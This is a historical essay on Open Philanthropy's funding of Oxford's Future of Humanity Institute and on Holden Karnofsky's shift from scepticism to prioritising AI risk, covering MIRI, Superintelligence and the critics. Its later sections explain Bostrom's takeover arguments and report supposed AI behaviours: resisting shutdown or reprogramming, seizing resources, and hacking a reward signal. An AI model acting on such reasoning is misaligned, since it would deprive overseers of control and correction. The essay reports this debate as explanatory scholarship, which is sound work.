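# Open Philanthropy's Funding of the Future of Humanity Institute and Its Adoption of AI Risk as a Priority

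## The funder and the institute before 2014

Open Philanthropy is an American grantmaker that took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of the money it directs comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2016 it made risks from advanced artificial intelligence a major priority, although Holden Karnofsky, who led it, had for years been sceptical of the people asking for money to work on them. It then became the largest funder of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford University from 2005 to 2024. FHI's director was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that machines far more capable than people could escape human control. Karnofsky later called the book's publication and reception the most dramatic step in his change of mind. It is hard to tell how much the book itself persuaded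 him, since he was also listening to AI researchers and had known people in Bostrom's circle since 2007, and harder to tell how the funding affected FHI.

### From GiveWell to Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Eight friends who worked in finance had been trying in their spare time to find out where to donate, but the foundations they asked for help refused to share what they knew. In 2007, according to GiveWell's *Our Story*, two of the eight, Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left their jobs, raised $300,000 from former coworkers and started GiveWell. It looked for charities that were what Karnofsky called "proven, cost-effective, scalable". That standard suits a charity that hands out bednets against malaria but excludes a philosophy institute almost by definition, because nobody can run a trial to find out whether a paper has lowered the chance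 of human extinction.

By early 2011 Karnofsky was wondering how GiveWell might judge ideas that could not meet the standard, and GiveWell Labs was the answer. In *Announcing GiveWell Labs*, Karnofsky (2011) named two constraints that the new project would escape. GiveWell had fixed its areas of work in advance and turned away charities outside them. It had also recommended charities without knowing how much money would follow, so it had to favour the few that could use almost any amount. GiveWell Labs would consider any giving opportunity in any sector, with about a quarter of GiveWell's research time and at least $1 million that donors had already promised. This was a modest start, since $1 million would have paid for roughly one year of FHI at its 2013 size.

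The larger sums came from Good Ventures, the foundation that Tuna and Moskovitz set up in 2011. They meant to give away most of their wealth within their lifetimes, and Tuna spent the first year asking philanthropists and advisers how to do it. She joined GiveWell's board that April and in December announced substantial grants to the charities GiveWell rated highest. In June 2012 the two organisations agreed to "act as a single team" wherever their interests overlapped. Karnofsky (2012) explained in *GiveWell and Good Ventures* that they would keep one list of priorities, use one process for handling requests, and divide the work by consensus. They remained separate legal entities, and each kept full authority over its own money.

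After that agreement, Karnofsky's opinions could influence the use of well over a million dollars. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, published by Open Philanthropy in 2016, he acknowledged that the organisation had deliberately designed its process to give a few key individuals, including him, major weight in choosing causes and grants. The history of his views on AI is therefore a large part of the history of the funder's views.

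In August 2014 GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project. According to Good Ventures' *Introducing the Open Philanthropy Project*, the two partners, GiveWell and Good Ventures, wanted a name that belonged to neither of them, and GiveWell wanted to keep its own brand for evidence-backed charities serving the global poor. At first the project had only its own name, logo and website, and its staff still worked for either GiveWell or Good Ventures. It became an independent organisation in June 2017 and at some point dropped "Project" from its name. By the time it was renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion.

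It chooses causes by three criteria:

- Importance: how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply.
- Neglectedness: how little philanthropic money the problem already attracts.
- Tractability: how much further progress philanthropic money could bring.

Neglectedness is a hard criterion to apply to AI. A new donor's money should go further on a problem that almost nobody funds, but a problem may also lack funding because it is imaginary, and from outside the two cases can look the same. Much of Karnofsky's early difficulty with AI risk was in telling them apart.

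### What FHI was for

FHI owed its existence to James Martin, a technology entrepreneur and futurist. In June 2005 Martin gave Oxford £60 million ($100 million at the time) for an interdisciplinary research school, according to Physics Today's *Oxford tackles the future* (2005). Later accounts put the total above £70 million. Bostrom, then a young philosopher at the university, had heard that Martin wanted to fund research on the future and made a case to Oxford's development office. According to FHI folklore, Bostrom also sat next to Martin at a dinner and won him over. Tom Ough's *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025) repeats the story but notes that Bostrom remembers no single turning point. FHI's share of the gift was small, enough to fund a few people for three years.

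The fullest account of FHI's work is its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg 2024). Anders Sandberg, who wrote it, was one of the first people Bostrom hired and stayed until the end, and he concedes that his history is neither unbiased nor complete. FHI's first big project was on human enhancement, not catastrophe. From 2006 to 2008 it worked on ENHANCE, an EU-funded study of the ethics of enhancement, and was responsible for the part on raising people's cognitive abilities. In 2008 it produced a roadmap for "whole brain emulation", the copying of a human mind into a computer. The same year Bostrom and Milan Ćirković published the essay collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, and FHI held a conference on the subject at which AI was one of several topics.

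A global catastrophic risk is a risk of worldwide disaster, whether or not humanity would recover. An existential risk is a risk of a disaster that would end humanity or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. In GiveWell's *A Conversation with Carl Shulman on September 25, 2013* (2013), Shulman, an FHI research associate, explained why the difference matters to donors. The harm from a disaster that humanity survives can be compared with the good that bednets do, in lives and economic damage. The harm from extinction depends much more on how one values people who do not exist yet. A donor who gives them great weight may put existential risk above everything else, while a donor who sees nothing bad about preventing future people from existing has far less reason to. Shulman also thought that AI was a larger existential risk than the others, because a nuclear winter would become less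 deadly with time and let survivors recover, whereas a hostile AI would keep getting more capable.

FHI also had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find, by evidence and argument, how to do the most good. One of the movement's founders, the philosopher Toby Ord, was an FHI researcher. In 2009 Ord and a graduate student now known as William MacAskill began the collaboration that produced Giving What We Can, a charity whose members pledge a tenth of their income. Like GiveWell, they were then concerned with poverty and disease in poor countries. The Chronicle of Philanthropy described effective altruism as a niche movement of philosophers, "techies" and financiers that included a couple, Tuna and Moskovitz, who might give away billions.

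FHI's turn to AI began with a book on existential risk that Bostrom started writing in 2009. The chapter on AI kept growing, and it became a research project with its own study group, then a series of side papers by colleagues, and finally *Superintelligence*. By about 2010 FHI was winding down its enhancement work, because its researchers had come to think that it would matter less over the coming years than catastrophic risks and AI. In January 2011 FHI held its first conference explicitly about AI and circulated an early manuscript of the book. The speakers included Demis Hassabis of the newly founded company DeepMind. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 to work on the technical side of AI safety. It hosted a second AI conference in December 2012 and a third in September 2013, where the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the keynote.

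All this happened years before Open Philanthropy made its first large grant to FHI, in March 2017, so the grant cannot have turned the institute towards AI.

### Who paid, and for what

Sandberg gives these figures for the years before Open Philanthropy. Martin's school at Oxford (now the Oxford Martin School) provided £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, and another £1.2 million between 2012 and 2014 for a programme on the impacts of future technology, to which a private donor added £225,000. The reinsurance company Amlin paid £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016. Private donors gave £760,000 before 2016. Sandberg puts the shares for 2005–2016 at 60% from the Martin School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors, which is consistent with these sums, about £4.2 million in all.

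The 60/20/20 split cannot cover all of FHI's income, though. It leaves out the EU money behind ENHANCE and the $1.8 million that FHI researchers won in 2015 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. That award alone was larger than Amlin's total funding. Open Philanthropy also examined FHI's finances for its *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) and found revenue of around £1 million a year, mostly from academic grants that were "lumpy and hard to predict". The 60/20/20 figures probably describe FHI's regular funders and exclude competitive research grants.

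FHI was small. In its first years it had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. By September 2013 it had the equivalent of 12 full-time staff and a budget of $1.1 million, including Oxford's overhead charges. The Martin School's funding ended in 2015, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018). In early 2017 FHI's unrestricted reserves were about £327,000, or about four months of spending, so it could not easily promise anyone a job beyond the end of the current grant.

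FHI's staff did a fair amount of work because somebody would pay for it. They produced 40 journal papers and 43 other articles and chapters between November 2005 and July 2007. Sandberg allows that some of this output served mainly to fulfil grants, and recalls pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise as respectable. In a 2011 discussion on the web forum LessWrong, under the post *Safety culture and the marginal effect of a dollar*, someone from FHI wrote that the institute had to "chase academic funding pots", which forced it into less relevant work. The commenter worried that private donors would then look at that work and decide not to give. A year later an FHI researcher, answering questions under *Room for more funding at the Future of Humanity Institute*, said that more money would free staff from "slavishly following the requirements of the grants" and would probably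 mean more work on AI risk.

FHI needed the income from the Amlin project, and Amlin wanted to understand a risk to the insurance industry. Insurers rely on the same few mathematical models of catastrophe, so an error in one model could harm all of them at once, much as shared mistakes had brought down banks in 2007–8. The collaboration ran from 2013 to 2016 and produced a scoring system for systemic risk in 2015. Sandberg judges the work useful and indirectly linked to FHI's interests but "not a natural fit", and FHI later handed it on to another Oxford institute. Ough writes more bluntly in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that FHI was "obliged" to do insurance research, though he adds that Sandberg found the subject fascinating. Ough's history was published in *Asterisk*, which has also received Open Philanthropy money. By April 2014 FHI consisted of its core research,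 the future technology programme and the Amlin collaboration, and the last two existed under agreements with particular funders.

Nearly all of this testimony comes from people at FHI, and some of them were talking to possible donors, so they had a reason to exaggerate the benefits of unrestricted money. It should probably be discounted only a little, because Sandberg was still making the complaint in 2024, when there was no institute left to raise money for, and the Amlin contract was real. A better reason for caution is that *Superintelligence*, the book that made FHI's name, was written during the lean years. Restricted funding took time and focus from FHI, but it did not prevent that book.

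GiveWell's notes on the 2013 interview with Shulman record that FHI's grants often pulled the institute's work towards the funders' interests, and that repeated applications took up staff time. They also record that no major philanthropist seemed to be giving in this area out of concern for future generations. Four months later, GiveWell Labs began to look into AI risk.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
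| 2007 | Karnofsky and Hassenfeld start GiveWell; Karnofsky first hears the case for AI risk |
| January 2011 | FHI holds its first conference explicitly about AI |
| September 2011 | GiveWell announces GiveWell Labs |
| May 2012 | Karnofsky publishes objections to funding the best-known AI-risk charity |
| June 2012 | GiveWell and Good Ventures announce their partnership |
| January 2014 | GiveWell Labs begins a first, shallow investigation of AI risk |
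| July 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
| August 2014 | GiveWell Labs becomes the Open Philanthropy Project |
| January 2015 | AI researchers and AI-risk advocates meet at a conference in Puerto Rico |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy makes AI risk a major priority |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy announces a grant of £1.6 million to FHI |
| June 2017 | Open Philanthropy becomes independent of GiveWell |
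| October 2018 | Oxford announces a further donation to FHI of up to £13.3 million |
| 2020 | Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy freezes FHI's hiring and fundraising |
| April 2024 | Oxford closes FHI |

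## Karnofsky's early objections to funding work on AI risk

In 2007 Karnofsky met several people, including Carl Shulman, who thought that preventing a catastrophe caused by AI might be the best use of a donor's money. They introduced him to the ideas of Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small charity then called the Singularity Institute. MIRI wanted the first machine vastly more intelligent than people to have goals that people would find acceptable. Karnofsky declined to recommend MIRI for years, and nearly all his published objections concern MIRI, not FHI.

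In a GiveWell blog post (GiveWell, 2010), Karnofsky called the risks and upsides of AI "enormous" and regretted that many people laughed at the subject. He still thought MIRI was a poor opportunity for a donor.

### Astronomical waste

Karnofsky's new acquaintances pointed him to an argument for putting existential risk above every other cause. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) began by estimating how many people could one day live among the stars. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10¹⁰ people, 10²³ people could be alive at once. A century has about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so every second of delay in settling those stars means the loss of more than 10¹³ (ten trillion) potential lives.

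Bostrom concluded from this that the chance of ever settling the stars matters far more than how soon it happens. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people can realistically cause or prevent lasts years or decades. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years, since 1% of a billion years is 10 million. Bostrom wrote that utilitarians could simplify their doctrine to the maxim "Minimize existential risk!"

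The argument needs three premises: future lives would be worth living, their value adds up however many there are, and a life in the far future counts as much as one now. Bostrom thought weaker versions of the last two would be enough. Like Shulman, he granted that the case is weaker for donors who see no value in creating future people. If nobody alive now would live to enjoy the settled galaxies, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of six billion people, a loss Bostrom put in the same range as the harm from poverty and disease.

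In *Conversation on existential risk* (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014), a discussion with two of MIRI's leaders, Karnofsky doubted two premises of the argument. He called the number of future lives guesswork and questioned whether creating a life is like saving one. He was willing to accept both premises for the sake of argument, but his main objection was that Bostrom's paper does not show which risk a donor should reduce, or that any charity can reduce it, so MIRI's supporters had to show both.

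### The silence of experts

In his 2016 account for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky recalled that the most important fact about MIRI had been its lack of impressive endorsements from people with relevant expertise. He felt unqualified to judge the arguments himself. He assumed that such an important topic would have a community of experts, and that MIRI's staff were not those experts. If the experts did not endorse MIRI, he thought, they most likely had strong counterarguments that they had not bothered to publish. Most people reason the same way, usually correctly, when an unknown clinic claims to cure cancer.

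In an exchange about MIRI that GiveWell published (Tallinn and Karnofsky 2011), Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported MIRI, cited Moshe Looks, a Google researcher working on general AI who had told developers at an Oxford conference that they should listen to Yudkowsky. Other supporters pointed to the investor Peter Thiel and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Karnofsky could find no public statement in which either man agreed with MIRI's specific views, and after watching both speak, he suspected that they disagreed.

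This reasoning works only if the silent experts had considered whether a powerful AI might escape control. If they had never thought about it, they could not have had an unstated refutation. In 2012 Karnofsky did not know whether they had, and he guessed that they had reasons for their silence.

### Tools and agents

Karnofsky set out his objections in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), which he posted on LessWrong in May 2012 after Cari Tuna and others had commented on a draft. GiveWell stood behind the decision not to recommend MIRI, but Karnofsky took sole responsibility for the arguments.

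MIRI hoped to develop a theory that would let programmers give a machine "Friendly" goals. Karnofsky asked readers to suppose that MIRI had built such a machine and had a formal argument for its safety, which 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked. He still put the chance of disaster above 90%. The programmers might have chosen the wrong values or formalised the right ones badly, or the machine might have a flawed model of the world. By MIRI's own reasoning, even a small error of this sort would probably be catastrophic, and nobody would have tested the theory before staking everything on it.

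Karnofsky thought it would be safer to build AI as a "tool" than as an "agent". Google Maps is a tool: it scores the possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver is free to ignore. An agent does the same calculation but then carries out the action it selects. Nearly all existing software ran as a tool or could easily do so, and he expected the same of highly intelligent software. He distinguished tools from what MIRI and FHI called "oracles", machines that answer questions but have goals of their own, so that people must keep them locked up. He complained that three FHI researchers, including Bostrom, had assumed in a paper on oracles that the machine would be an agent.

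If Karnofsky was right, MIRI was preparing for the dangerous AI design and ignoring the safe one. People could use a very intelligent tool to work on safety, and its help might make any earlier theory worthless. He thought it over 90% likely that MIRI's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would come to seem meaningless or unimportant. He had told Tallinn that some of MIRI's work was like designing Facebook before anyone used the Internet. He concluded that, most probably, MIRI's work would have no effect on the risk of extinction, and if it had one, it would increase the risk.

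MIRI's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, admitted that MIRI had never clearly answered Karnofsky's point about tools in writing. Yudkowsky then answered it at length, arguing that a tool that proposes a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer has to explain the proposal to people who cannot check it. Its designers must therefore specify what counts as a good explanation, and a bad specification could lead the program to mislead its users. In a comment under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he wrote more briefly that a program built on the wrong mathematics goes wrong in much the same way whatever its designer calls it. He did not deny that tools might be somewhat safer, but he argued that judging how much safer would take the kind of specialist MIRI wanted to train.

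A system administrator in the same discussion gave what may be the more telling reply. He routinely wrote programs that answered a question, and once they did so reliably, he let them act with as little human input as possible, just to save himself work. Karnofsky had foreseen that someone might turn a tool into an agent, but he had imagined a power-hungry programmer who would ignore any safety theory anyway.

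Karnofsky's point about testing still holds. Even if the line between tools and agents is blurred, a design that people can try out and correct is safer than one that has to be right the first time. He later lost much of his confidence in the distinction between tools and agents, partly because of the direction AI research took.

### MIRI's competence

Since MIRI was not repeating work that had already succeeded elsewhere, Karnofsky thought he had to judge it by its people, and he was not impressed. In 2009 MIRI had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget of $541,080. Its supporters seemed to believe they were unusually rational, but they had few achievements. They also avoided projects, such as commercial inventions, whose success outsiders could measure. He later added that MIRI's staff had seriously thought they might build general AI themselves, well ahead of everyone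 else.

MIRI's activities also seemed to have little to do with its aims. When Karnofsky (2011) interviewed MIRI staff that February, the first project they listed was a panel of experts to make sense of the academic literature on subjects such as diet.

MIRI conceded much of this. In a comment under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Muehlhauser, who had joined as a researcher in September 2011, listed recent reforms, including consolidated bank accounts that three or four people checked regularly. When he became director, he phoned MIRI's advisers, and most said that nobody from MIRI had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky wrote that he had lacked the ability to run MIRI and had known it. He had a better defence of how MIRI handled the theft. In the discussion under Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, he explained that the board had expected donors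 to punish MIRI for disclosing the loss and had disclosed it anyway. Muehlhauser knew of another charity that had kept a larger theft secret.

Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky also argued that MIRI was more than a project to build one kind of machine, and that the world needed an organisation for specialists in the whole problem of AI risk. Karnofsky replied that an organisation with a broader mission had to be more impressive.

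In the 2012 post, he still described reducing global catastrophic risks, especially those that might cause extinction, as a promising area that GiveWell Labs planned to investigate. He advised donors who were set on the cause to put their money aside in a fund until a better option than MIRI appeared.

### Pascal's Mugging

Many of MIRI's supporters told Karnofsky that none of these doubts mattered because, with so much at stake, even a tiny chance of success would make MIRI the best charity. He regarded this argument as a form of Pascal's Mugging, a thought experiment that came from MIRI. In it, a stranger threatens to use magic powers to harm an enormous number of people unless he is given five dollars. However unlikely the threat is, the stranger can name a number of people large enough to make paying look like the better bet.

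Karnofsky had published his answer the year before, in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics.

The post uses an example from BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers by their reviews. The site treats every beer as if it already had ten reviews at the site's average score, which was then 3.66. A beer with one five-star review therefore scores about 3.78, and a beer with a hundred five-star reviews scores about 4.88. Statisticians call the average a prior, meaning what one would expect before seeing evidence about a particular beer. The less evidence there is, the closer the score stays to the prior.

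For charities, Karnofsky proposed a prior in the shape of a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. Someone then produces an estimate *x* of how much good a particular donation would do. The estimate contains an error, also normally distributed, with standard deviation *e*. The adjusted expectation is the average of *m* and *x*, each weighted by the inverse of its variance (the square of its standard deviation):

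adjusted expectation = (*m*/*s*² + *x*/*e*²) / (1/*s*² + 1/*e*²)

Suppose that a typical donation does 1 unit of good, with a standard deviation of 1. An advocate claims that a certain donation would do 1,000 units, but the claim is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of 1,000. The prior has a weight of 1 and the claim a weight of one in a million. The formula gives (1 + 1,000/1,000,000) / (1 + 1/1,000,000), or about 1.001, so the claim has raised the donor's expectation by a tenth of one per cent. The same claim would count for much more if it were precise:

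| Standard deviation of the error in an estimate of 1,000 | Adjusted expectation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 500.5 |
| 10 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 1.10 |
| 1,000 | 1.001 |

When the error grows in proportion to the claim, the adjusted value eventually falls as the claim gets larger. With a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a claim of *X* with an error of *X* has an adjusted value of *X*/(*X*² + 1), which is a half when *X* is 1 and about a thousandth when *X* is 1,000. Karnofsky contrasted this with a common attempt at caution, assuming a 99.99% chance that the estimate is worthless. That assumption reduces a claim of 1,000 to 0.1 but a claim of a billion only to 100,000, so larger claims still rank higher.

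The formula also explains why anyone who compares many rough estimates and picks the highest can expect to be disappointed. The highest estimate probably ranks first partly because of an error in its favour. Coverage Critic's *The optimizer's curse & wrong-way reductions* (2019) points out that this happens even when the estimates are unbiased, but argues that precise probabilities cannot capture every kind of uncertainty. Karnofsky himself trusted his intuitions more than the model, and thought that donors could rarely make the adjustment formally because nobody knows the right prior for a charity.

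The argument is most open to attack on its choice of prior. Toby Ord of FHI agreed, in a comment under the post, that donors should adjust rough estimates, but he denied that a normal or log-normal prior suits Pascal's Mugging. In the worked example, a true value of 1,000 lies 999 standard deviations above the mean, so anyone who adopts that prior has ruled out such a value before seeing any evidence. If instead one project in a million is worth a billion units, the average project is worth about 1,000 units before anyone makes an estimate, and the donor's task is to find the rare project that is worth so much. Karnofsky answered that the bell curve was a better approximation than Ord allowed and that most of his argument did not depend on it. The second claim holds for his general advice to distrust rough estimates, but it is much harder to defend for his result that larger claims deserve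 less weight, because that result does depend on the shape of the prior.

Yudkowsky made a different objection under *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, arguing that a claim does not become improbable just because it would have large consequences. Global warming has vast consequences, he argued, but nobody should demand extraordinary proof of it, because standard physics predicts that carbon dioxide will trap heat.

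Karnofsky acknowledged in 2012 that MIRI's leaders did not rely on tiny probabilities, but for some time he still thought Pascal's Mugging was his main disagreement with most of MIRI's supporters. He later noticed, as he recalled for Open Philanthropy, that key staff at MIRI and FHI generally gave positive reasons for thinking their main scenarios fairly likely, sometimes meaning "at least 1%" or "at least 10%". People would not call it Pascal's Mugging if an engineer warned of a 1% chance that a bridge would fall. The chance that any one donation prevents the disaster may still be minute, but so is the chance that one vote decides a national election, and people do not usually think voters are being tricked. When the estimated probability of disaster is 1% or more, the dispute is about whether the estimate is sound.

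### What could have changed his mind

Karnofsky argued that tools are less dangerous than agents, that people cannot safely stake everything on an untested theory, and that a normal prior is the right one. Praise for a book could not answer these objections, which needed counterarguments. He also doubted MIRI's competence because of its record, which only MIRI could improve. But experts could remove his objection that they were silent about the idea just by taking it seriously in public.

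Some of the other objections also depended on experts' silence. Karnofsky came to think the tool argument was important partly because it could explain why experts ignored MIRI, and because friends in technical fields found it intuitive. If AI researchers turned out not to hold that view, he would have less reason to trust it. Expert opinion could affect even the Bayesian adjustment, since agreement between people who had studied the question independently would reduce the error in the estimate.

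It is less certain how much the silence influenced Karnofsky at the time. He treated it as the most important fact about MIRI in 2016, when he knew that he had misread it. In the 2012 post, it is one of several doubts about MIRI's competence, listed well below the arguments about AI. But he had raised it with MIRI in the 2011 interview, so he did not invent the concern in hindsight.

In the 2012 post, Karnofsky also described what could change his mind. He promised to read up to 50,000 words of official replies, and MIRI's replies totaled 13,940 words. He wrote that he might also change his view if MIRI secured more impressive achievements or endorsements.

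## The view that Bostrom's book changed the funder's mind

*Superintelligence* came out in July 2014, two years after Karnofsky had listed what might change his mind about MIRI, and by early 2015 he thought the risk was real. The simplest explanation is that Bostrom persuaded him, but Karnofsky's own account is slightly different. He had skimmed the book before its release and thought its message very close to what MIRI had been arguing for years without much success. The reaction of other people, particularly AI researchers, surprised him.

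### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Open Philanthropy's 2015 report *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives the fullest account of what the funder took from Bostrom's book. In it, Open Philanthropy recommended the book as the most detailed argument for the risk of one kind of accident, in which people lose control of a highly capable AI agent.

Bostrom starts from the possibility that machines will match people at most intellectual work, perhaps within decades. He thinks that progress from there to far greater ability could be quick, and he describes its speed with a fraction:

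speed of improvement = effort spent on improving the system / difficulty of improving it

Research effort grows slowly while people do the research, but once the machine can do it, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one. Progress then accelerates unless further improvements become harder just as fast. Open Philanthropy found some support for this in human evolution. Little time separates humans from their hominid ancestors, so the gap in intelligence may be small on some absolute scale, yet only humans have had an enormous impact on the biosphere. But Open Philanthropy was highly uncertain about how fast progress would be, and pointed out that chess programs took decades to get from the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone.

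A highly intelligent machine need not share human goals. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, had called this the orthogonality thesis: more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. But whatever its final goal, the machine would have reason to seek the same few things, which Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. Computing power, raw materials and greater intelligence help with almost any goal. The machine would also have reason, even without malice, to stop people from switching it off or reprogramming it, because either would probably keep it from achieving its present goal.

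One of Bostrom's illustrations is an AI whose only goal is to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. It turns the Solar System, including the people who wanted the answer, into computing hardware. A proof found with AI settled the hypothesis in November 2026 without any such catastrophe. That is only weak evidence against Bostrom, because his scenario requires an agent powerful enough to overcome all human resistance.

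The last part of the argument is that people will find it hard to give a machine the right goal. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, explained why in a passage reproduced in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk*. Suppose that a situation has *n* variables and the machine's objective depends on only *k* of them. The machine will often push the others to extreme values if that helps with those *k*. For example, a car whose only objective is a short journey will drive as fast as its engine allows, because the objective leaves out the passengers' safety. Russell compared this to King Midas, who got what he asked for. He and Karnofsky both used the term "value alignment problem" for the problem of making a powerful AI pursue what people intend and not a flawed specification of it. The machine may understand what people meant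 and still pursue the goal it has.

The orthogonality thesis shows only that a very capable machine could have a harmful goal. Bostrom's conclusion that it probably would have one depends on two further claims, that good goals are hard to specify and that progress will be too quick for people to correct their mistakes as they go. Open Philanthropy called the whole argument "highly speculative" but thought the scenarios plausible enough to prepare for.

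### The investigation before the book

GiveWell Labs started its shallow investigation in January 2014, six months before Bostrom's book was published. It wanted to find out why computer scientists had paid so little attention to the arguments for AI risk. Alexander Berger of GiveWell interviewed three professors, two of them together with Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student at Stanford.

Tom Mitchell, who chaired the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, was the most sceptical. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014* (2014), he thought that advanced AI was probably not a significant concern for the next 20 to 40 years and that computer viruses and privacy mattered more. He argued that criminals have an incentive to write viruses, whereas few researchers have any incentive to build an AI that threatens society. This argument does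 not apply to Bostrom's scenarios, in which people cause disasters unintentionally by giving an AI a goal such as making paperclips or finding a proof. Mitchell allowed that a threat might arise by accident in the very long run.

Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University had more technical doubts. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014), he said he saw no evidence that machines were likely to improve themselves in an accelerating chain reaction. Learning systems ran out of memory long before that. CALO, a digital assistant he had worked on for the US military, filled its disk drives in about a week. He also saw little economic reason to automate tasks that people already do well. Still, he said he would be happy for a foundation to fund meetings on AI safety. He did not think AI researchers were especially well placed to judge the dangers, just as the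 inventors of jet propulsion could not say whether people would use it for speed records or bombers.

Russell already agreed with much of Bostrom's case. GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) records him saying that AI risks needed attention now, and that Bostrom's "paperclip argument" applied both to goals that programmers write down and to goals that a machine learns from rewards. He also gave reasons for his colleagues' silence, none of which was a counterargument. Many associated the subject with science fiction and a fringe without technical credentials, some took any talk of danger as an attack on their field, and most were busy with problems that would matter sooner. So four months before the book appeared, a leading expert had given GiveWell roughly the explanation that Karnofsky would later accept.

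Berger summed up the position that June in GiveWell's *Potential global catastrophic risk focus areas* (2014). He ranked AI third among the candidates, behind biosecurity and geoengineering research, and guessed that it would get less money than either. He was inclined to defer to most experts, who seemed unconcerned about powerful autonomous agents. But he had not seen any credible AI researchers publish a rigorous assessment justifying their lack of concern, and he thought funding one might be worthwhile even if it concluded that the experts were right.

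Karnofsky added a note to the post because he disagreed. He thought the stakes were large enough to justify work on AI even if the work had a fairly low probability of making a difference. He wrote that GiveWell was trying to learn whether people were inactive because of "justified confidence that action is not needed now" or despite a reasonable possibility that action would help. He guessed that action might well help, and if so, he hoped to make AI a priority.

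### The reception and the critics

The book sold well for a work of philosophy. In August 2014 Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Reviewers in the general press found it speculative and sometimes hard to read, but most thought the subject deserved attention. Bill Gates and Sam Altman, who later headed OpenAI, praised the book in 2015.

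Most of the public criticism that Open Philanthropy later cited came from a discussion on the website Edge in November 2014, which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier opened. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) asked readers to imagine cheap, 3D-printed drones that kill people. He argued that it makes little difference whether teenagers or an AI directs them, because the harm comes from the drones, and that society should be working out how to control such devices. In MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014), Luke Muehlhauser answered several of the participants. He compared Lanier's claim to saying that humans rule the planet because of their hands and not their intelligence. Muehlhauser's argument is stronger, since Lanier assumes a weapon that already exists, while Bostrom is worried about an agent that finds means nobody has thought to guard.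 But Lanier also thought that talk of machines taking over distracted people from harms already under way, such as the use of translators' work to build translation software without paying them. Muehlhauser's comparison does not address this complaint, and a donor has to weigh it even if Bostrom is right.

The psychologist Steven Pinker objected that fears of AI project an "alpha-male psychology" onto machines, and that being smart is not the same as wanting something. Muehlhauser pointed out that Pinker's second point agreed with the orthogonality thesis. In Bostrom's view, a machine would seek power, as it would seek electricity, because power is useful. The technology writer Kevin Kelly did not see what an AI would gain by making itself impossible to alter. Bostrom's answer was that an agent is more likely to achieve its goal if it still has that goal in the future.

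The physicist Lee Smolin thought the case rested on Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power. Muehlhauser replied that it did not, and that he and Bostrom expected human-level AI later than most leading AI scientists. In a survey of the most-cited scientists, the median answer had been a 10% chance by 2024 and a 50% chance by 2050. Given what AI can do in 2026, Muehlhauser and Bostrom probably expected human-level AI too late, and Mitchell's 20 to 40 years without significant concern looks far too long.

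Other sceptics doubted that machines could have minds at all. Utopia or Dystopia's *Is AI a Myth* (2014) lists among them the philosopher John Searle, who had written on the subject in *The New York Review of Books* that October. Searle's "Chinese Room" thought experiment is meant to show that a computer can behave cleverly without understanding anything. Russell, who joined the Edge discussion late, wrote that the primary concern was not consciousness but "the ability to make high-quality decisions". A chess program can beat a grandmaster without understanding that it is playing chess. Russell also disagreed with the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thought the dangerous kind of AI might be centuries away. Expert scepticism can prove wrong quickly, as it did in 1933, when Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine" and the physicist Leo Szilard thought of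 the nuclear chain reaction the next day.

Russell concluded that many participants in the Edge discussion were answering weak arguments, about Moore's law or machines that turn evil, and ignoring the substantial ones. Open Philanthropy agreed, and regarded the discussion as broadly representative of the arguments it had seen against worrying about AI, which it found largely unconvincing.

### Stronger objections

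Some of the better objections appear in Open Philanthropy's own report. More limited AI, such as a system that reads scientific papers and proposes experiments, might transform the world before anyone builds a general agent, and the risks would then differ from those Bostrom described. A machine with a badly chosen goal might also do something useless instead of dangerous. If its goal is to maximise a reward signal, it could hack itself and set the signal to its maximum. Bostrom had considered this case and thought the machine might still seize resources to protect the signal.

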